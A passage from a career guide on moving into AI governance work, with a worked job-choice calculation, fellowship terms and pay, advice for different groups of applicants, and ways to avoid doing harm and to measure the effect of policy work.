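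The work most likely to stay human in AI governance is work that depends on relationships, judgement or accountable office. An official may tell someone they have trusted for years what a minister is really worried about, but is unlikely to type it into a chatbot. Judgement includes deciding which of 50 well-written proposals should get a senator's only free hour, when nobody can check the answer for years. Accountable office means a position, such as judge, minister or regulator, whose holder the public can question, sue or remove. AI can draft a decision to fine a company, but under present law a person has to make and defend it.

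There are good reasons to doubt all three. Officials may stop needing a think tank's trusted expert if their own AI system gives better advice. "Judgement" may turn out to mean only the tasks that AI can't do yet. And an official who signs whatever an AI system recommends is still formally accountable, but contributes little. Todd is very uncertain how much work people will still do. He cites an economic model by Epoch AI in which wages eventually crash if AI can do every task, but keep rising if people must still do just 1% of them. Laws that reserve some decisions for people could keep some tasks for them, but governments can change those laws.

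Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI needs a job in which a person can make a difference until the dangerous period is over, even if that job won't exist in 40 years. Todd advises people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, according to the summary in SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). For now, that advice counts against jobs that consist mainly of summarising papers or drafting routine memos. MATS's interviewees expect a similar decline in demand for junior technical staff.

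Automation also changes the replacement term in the formula. Employers that couldn't find a researcher used to leave the work undone, but now they may give it to an AI system. If the system does the work 70% as well, a researcher who would have added 10 units adds only 3. This is less likely to happen to a negotiator whom officials trust, at least for the next few years.

### A civil servant with four options

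Suppose a civil servant has spent 12 years writing and enforcing rules at an American federal agency and wants to work on AI. They are considering a one-year research fellowship, a job as an AI adviser in a state legislature, a chief of staff role at a think tank, and a lobbying job at an advocacy group. All the numbers below are invented and measure units of good done per year. If the civil servant left the agency, 10 units would go undone.

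The fellowship produces nothing in its first year. After that, the civil servant would produce 32 a year, and the person who would otherwise get the place would produce 22. With a seven-year median, the year's delay cuts these to 29 and 20. The think tank produces 300 a year, which the chief of staff would raise by 15% and the runner-up by 10%. The runner-up for the state legislature job knows little about AI and would achieve half as much. The advocacy group's runner-up has fewer contacts in government.

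| | Research fellowship | State legislature | Chief of staff | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 29 | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Replacement's output | −20 | −20 | −30 | −22 |
| Displaced candidate elsewhere | +5 | +8 | +8 | +5 |
| Given up at the agency | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Gain from taking the job** | **4** | **18** | **13** | **15** |
| Chance of an offer | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
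| **Gain from applying** | **0.8** | **5.4** | **2.6** | **6.0** |

A failed application causes no further loss, because the civil servant can stay at the agency. The chief of staff role has the highest output but comes third because the think tank has a good runner-up. The state job is the best one to accept, but if there is time for only one application, the best choice is the advocacy group. With time for several, the civil servant should apply to at least the top three, then ignore the chance of an offer when choosing among the offers that arrive.

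The chance of the state job matters again if the advocacy group makes an offer and wants an answer before the legislature has decided. Accepting the offer gains 15, while turning it down for a 30% chance of the state job gains 5.4 on average. The civil servant should wait only if they think that chance is above 83%.

The top three are so close that small errors could change their order. One way to decide what to investigate is to change one input at a time until a different job comes first:

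- **The chance that the think tank would leave its post empty.** The table assumes that this is zero. If it is above about 23%, the chief of staff role becomes the best job. If the post would certainly stay empty, there is no runner-up to subtract and the gain is 35, almost twice that of the state job.
- **The civil servant's output after the fellowship.** This would have to rise from 32 to more than 47 before the fellowship came first. An increase of nearly half is a lot to hope for from one year.

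The civil servant should therefore find out whether the think tank's post would otherwise stay empty before trying to improve the estimate for the fellowship. A 23% chance of that is quite plausible, because employers often find chiefs of staff hard to recruit. One conversation with the hiring manager could settle the question. The civil servant could ask how long the post has been open, whether anyone else has passed the work test, and what the think tank will do if they turn the job down.

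Other facts matter less or are harder to learn. The date of AGI hardly affects this choice, because the fellowship would come last even if its training took no time. The effect of a good chief of staff matters a great deal, because that job would also come first if it raised the think tank's output by 17% instead of 15%. No hiring manager can predict the effect that precisely, but people who have worked for the director may know whether the director would let a chief of staff change anything.

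## Testing fit, entering the field and avoiding harm

The civil servant's figures depend partly on how good they would be at work they have never done. People can learn a good deal about this in evenings and weekends, before leaving their jobs. Some of the quickest tests also produce work that employers ask to see, such as a published memo.

### From a few evenings' work to a new job

These steps run roughly from cheap to costly. Apart from the course, the times are rough guesses.

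| Step | Cost | Reason to go on | Reason to stop or change direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a public consultation | One or two days | An official follows up, or the final text reflects the point | Working through the draft rule was a chore from start to finish |
| Publish a two-page memo | A week of evenings | Someone who works on the subject asks for more | Informed readers can't tell what an official should do differently |
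| Talk to 20 to 30 people | 10 to 15 hours, plus arranging it | The dull parts of the job sound bearable | The last five conversations changed nothing, so it is time to try the work |
| Take a course | 40 hours | The person keeps reading after it ends | They skip the reading by the third week |
| Do a part-time project | Five hours a week for three months | Someone uses the result | Halfway through, nobody has agreed to use it |
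| Join a fellowship or placement | Three months to a year, often at lower pay | The supervisor would hire them | The supervisor wouldn't, and gives convincing reasons |
| Take a job | Whatever they give up elsewhere | Decisions change because of their work | After a year none has, and the manager can't say what would help |

A government planning a new rule often publishes a draft and invites comments. Submitting a comment tests a person's fit better than reading about policy does, because they have to propose actual wording. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that contributing to consultations can count as policy experience. The leaders surveyed also strongly advised people to publish their work so that employers can see what they can do. Getting no reply to a submission means little, because consultations can draw many of them. The UN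 received 1,534 before its Geneva meeting.

A good memo names one decision, the person who will make it and the change the writer wants. The memo may also be useful in an application to TechCongress, which places technologists with members of Congress and asks applicants for one. In conversations, the best questions are about ordinary work, such as what the person did last Tuesday and whether anyone used the result. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 such conversations aren't unusual for someone entering a new part of Washington.

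BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course that takes six days full-time or six weeks part-time. A three-month fellowship takes about 480 hours, so taking a 40-hour course first saves time on average if there is more than an 8% chance of learning from it that the fellowship would be a mistake. Several leaders told Barnes that a course or fellowship can be enough AI training for someone with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research.

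BlueDot's *Grants* lists project grants of up to $20,000, with a 15-minute application. The average grant so far is about $3,200, which would pay for a few weeks of work at most.

Rejections are weaker evidence than they feel, because fellowships accept so few people. If decisions are independent, someone with a 10% chance at each of ten programmes has a 35% chance of being rejected by all ten, and someone with a 3% chance at each has a 74% chance. A person who initially thought these two cases equally likely should therefore raise the probability that they are in the 3% case only from 50% to 68% after ten rejections. Failing several work tests is more informative, because someone has read the work.

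It helps to write down a stopping rule before starting. BlueDot asks applicants for its *Career Transition Grants*, which pay for full-time moves into the field, to provide milestones, tests and decision points. People paying their own way can set these too. For example, someone might decide to publish two memos and apply for eight posts by the end of June, and to return to their old profession if by then they have passed no work test and nobody has asked for more of their work. Someone who passes the tests but finds no vacancy could instead take a job in a neighbouring field and apply again.

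### Programmes and their terms

Most fellowships place people in an office temporarily, so the fellow and the office can both see whether the arrangement works. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, though some would have found such work anyway. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in roles closer to policy.

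GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* give the terms of its shorter fellowships. The American Political Science Association (APSA) also runs a congressional fellowship, described in its *Prospective Fellow Resources*. Where the latest pay isn't public, the table gives pay from an earlier year.

| Route | Length and pay | Main restriction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
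| Horizon Fellowship, Washington | Juniors: six months, $78,000 base salary. Others: 12 months, $130,000, or $190,000 and up for senior fellows | Juniors can join only think tanks | 2027 round closed in August |
| TechCongress, Washington | 11 or 13 months; $96,720 a year for senior fellows in 2026 | US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a scheme for some immigrants who arrived as children | Opens in summer 2027 |
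| APSA, Washington | 9.5 months; $66,000 in 2025–26 | Foreigners must arrange their own visa or work permit | Closes in January |
| GovAI, Washington | Three months, $21,000 | Right to work in the US | Summer 2027 round closed in November |
| GovAI, London | Three months, £12,000 | In person, but GovAI can sponsor visas | Summer 2027 round closed in November |
| Talos, Brussels | Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels, then a possible paid placement of four to six months | Strong preference for EU citizens | 2026 round closed in April |
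| EU AI Office, Brussels | One-year contract, extendable to six years | EU citizens who know two EU languages | Call closed in September |

EU citizens who missed the AI Office's call can prepare for another by registering in the EU's database for contract staff, which is always open. The European Commission will recruit only people who have registered. They may later have to take a multiple-choice test, and passing it doesn't guarantee a job. Applying to Talos may take up to five hours, including the form, the work test and the interviews, judging by the stages that Talos Network described for its 2025 round.

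Party affiliation limits the jobs people can get in Washington almost as much as citizenship does. 80,000 Hours warns that any past association with one party, even a donation, effectively ties a person to that party for many jobs. *The US AI policy landscape* adds that switching parties later is rare in Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Democratic staff will usually have more influence there. Political appointments in the executive branch will still go mostly to Republicans. Civil service posts and some think tanks are nonpartisan.

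Conservatives can enter the field through the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), many people who attended the short workshop later joined this fellowship or one of Horizon's programmes. AI advocacy has few people whom Republicans trust, so this route could be especially valuable.

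Security clearance requirements can rule people out for reasons they didn't expect. In the US, current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana use in states that allow it. TechCongress doesn't require a clearance, but committees that do may be reluctant to take its fellows. In Britain, the AI Security Institute says ordinary vetting usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. Not every post needs vetting, so newcomers may want to check each advertisement.

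### Students

Students usually give up less than anyone else by trying a job, so it can be reasonable for them to take one that mainly teaches them how institutions work. Interns in Congress spend much of the day answering phones, as *The US AI policy landscape* points out, but they also meet people and learn how an office makes decisions.

TechCongress accepts new master's and PhD graduates, but not people who have only a bachelor's degree and no work experience. A new bachelor's graduate can apply to be a junior Horizon fellow, and GovAI's Washington fellowship is open to promising undergraduates. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior post takes so long.

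Sources disagree about the value of graduate school. BlueDot generally won't fund a master's or PhD because it considers them an indirect route for most people, while 80,000 Hours says a policy master's is particularly useful in Washington. A sensible compromise is to identify a specific job first and enrol only if employers require the degree for it.

### Mid-career professionals

Someone with a mortgage may be unable to leave a permanent job for three months' pay, but several programmes fit around a job. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes nine months of remote mentoring and introductions. The optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first month or so, and the rest of the programme usually takes less than two hours a week. Participants can request up to $100,000, for example to cover the months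 between jobs.

GovAI runs a free 12-week evening programme, at five hours a week, for people already working in US policy. It can sometimes offer them its Washington fellowship part-time, and it sometimes adjusts its London fellowship for exceptional senior candidates. The civil servant with four options could use one of these to test the research fellowship without giving up the 10 units of good they do at the agency. They could also ask the agency for a project on AI, which would require even less of them.

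People ready to leave have better-paid choices than they did a year ago. Horizon's new senior fellowship is for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, including extensive leadership. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship sends people with government experience to executive branch offices as soon as possible. Someone who would rather start an organisation to fill a gap can apply at any time to be an entrepreneur-in-residence at GovAI, which offers a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money through partner funders.

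### Technical researchers

A technical researcher's main uncertainty is whether they can make a technical point useful to someone who will never read the paper behind it. They can test this by taking a bill that calls for "evaluation" of AI models and writing one page on what the evaluator would do, what it would cost and what result should stop a release. If a lawyer can turn the page into a clause, the researcher has a rare skill.

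Researchers can help policymakers while keeping their present jobs, and even a small explanation can matter a great deal. According to a second-hand account, one influential policymaker didn't know that modifying a trained model takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Learning this apparently moved the policymaker towards restricting models that anyone can download.

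Technical researchers who want to move into governance can apply to TechCongress, for specialist posts at the AI Office, or to the AI Security Institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas. The technical work they would give up still counts against moving. For example, a researcher who is close to a reliable test for hidden loyalties may do more for governance by finishing it.

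### People outside the US, UK and EU

Britain is the easiest of the three for most foreigners to enter. GovAI accepts applicants from anywhere, and ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge, offers £10,000 for ten weeks with visa support. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also accepts people from all countries for its winter fellowship in Cambridge, which pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for those who relocate.

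Commonwealth citizens, including Indians, Nigerians and Canadians, meet the AI Security Institute's nationality rules for non-technical jobs. But the institute mentions visa sponsorship only for technical jobs, so candidates who need sponsorship should ask about it before applying.

Remote work is possible but has limits. In 2026, IAPS paid fellows $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, and let them work from anywhere after two initial weeks in Washington, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *The 2026 Fully Funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*. BlueDot can't send grants to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Coefficient Giving is another possible source of money for career changes and accepts applications all year.

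Many people would do more good in their home country. A foreigner in Washington competes with thousands of Americans for jobs that mostly require citizenship, whereas someone who knows the parliament in Nairobi or Jakarta may face almost no competition. The ControlAI campaign in Canada suggests how much one capable person can do where few others are doing this work. The best first test of fit is to ask three officials or legislators' aides in the home country what they would like explained.

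### How well-meant work does harm

80,000 Hours thinks work in the US government carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance jobs, partly because bad policies are hard to reverse. It advises people to rule out actions that might do great damage and to take on projects that match their abilities. A blog post needs less checking than a draft law because mistakes in it are easier to correct.

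**Making the issue partisan.** Early signs of this are that only one party's offices reply, or that a politician uses a proposal to attack opponents. The simplest precautions are to have someone from the other party read a proposal before it goes out, and to offer both parties the same briefing in the same week. But someone who refuses to act without support from both parties gives each of them a veto, and a good state bill may fail while its supporters look for a sponsor from the other party.

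**Suggesting that a risk is under control.** If a government team tests a model for two of six dangers and a minister then announces that the model is safe, the public is worse informed than before, even if the team's work was honest. Warning signs include a company citing the team's report as a reason to do nothing more, and summaries that leave out the report's limits. The team can state in the first paragraph what it didn't test, agree on the announcement's wording beforehand, and publicly correct any misuse. Too many caveats also do harm, because an official can't act on a report that commits to nothing.

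Newcomers can damage the relationships their colleagues have built with officials. A new fellow might email a senator's aide to demand a licensing law, unaware that a colleague has spent four months persuading the same aide to consider audits. The aide now thinks the group is disorganised and may stop answering both of them. Warning signs include colleagues learning about a meeting from the official, or a friendly contact who stops replying. Newcomers should find out who already knows an office, make clear whom they speak for and keep what officials tell them in confidence. If they are told an office is "already covered", they should ask when anyone last spoke to it.

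**Acting alone where others held back.** Suppose five groups are each considering a ballot measure that would lose badly and scare legislators away from the subject. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea, there is a 41% chance that at least one will launch it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. With more groups, the most optimistic one is more likely to act, and the others suffer the consequences too.

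If several competent people know about an obvious opportunity and none of them has taken it, that is a warning sign. Before acting, a person should ask some of them why. They may simply have lacked time, which is no reason to hold back.

Letting anyone veto the plan is just as bad. If the measure would win and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that someone blocks it. A majority vote would go wrong less than 1% of the time in either case if people's mistakes were independent. In real groups they are less independent, because members share sources and funders. Someone with evidence that the others lack, such as an employee who has seen alarming test results, should share it if possible. If they can't, they have less reason to defer to the group.

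### Telling whether policy work has an effect

A law can take years to pass, and dozens of people may claim credit for it. TechCongress tells its fellows that passing legislation during the fellowship is rare, and judges them more by what they learn. Someone who waits for a law before judging their own work will wait too long, so they need intermediate results and a record of how things stood at the start. Before approaching an office, they should write down:

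- the current text or the official's stated position, with the date
- the change they want, in one sentence
- who else is asking for it
- the chance that it will happen without them, ideally as estimated by a colleague with no stake in the answer
- the date on which they will check

Some results are much better evidence than others:

| Result | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed wording appears in a bill or guidance | Someone with authority may have used the work | Whether another group proposed it first |
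| An official changes position | The argument or evidence may have helped | What the official says changed their mind |
| An official later asks for advice | The earlier advice was useful | Whether they act on the new advice |
| Meetings held | The person was busy | What any office did differently afterwards |
| Downloads | People opened the file | Whether anyone who makes decisions read it |

For example, the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings show how hard its staff worked, but the evidence of its influence is that three offices accepted its edits.

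The estimates written beforehand become useful once there are several of them. Suppose an advocate makes ten requests, each of which had a 20% chance of succeeding anyway. About two should succeed by luck. Three successes mean little, because three or more would happen by luck about a third of the time. If five succeed, the advocate has probably made a difference, because five or more would happen by luck only 3% of the time. This works only if the requests were fairly independent and the advocate estimated the 20% honestly, because underestimating what would have happened anyway makes an advocate look more effective.

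An advocate who doesn't have time to visit every office can also run a rough experiment. If they have 40 offices on their list and time for 20 this spring, they could choose the 20 at random and compare the number of supporters in each group in the autumn. With so few offices, only a large gap, such as ten supporters against two, would mean much. They should leave the committee chair's office out of the draw and visit it regardless.

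Shared credit causes a different problem. If a clause needed a researcher, a lobbyist and a legislator's aide to pass, each can truthfully say that it depended on them. That is the right way for the researcher to judge whether their time was well spent, given what the others did. But a funder who adds up the three claims will count the same clause three times.

Even an amended text shows only that someone had influence, since the amendment may be mistaken or companies may ignore it. A year after an audit requirement takes effect, someone who helped to pass it should read some of the audits and find out whether they led any company to change a test or delay a release.
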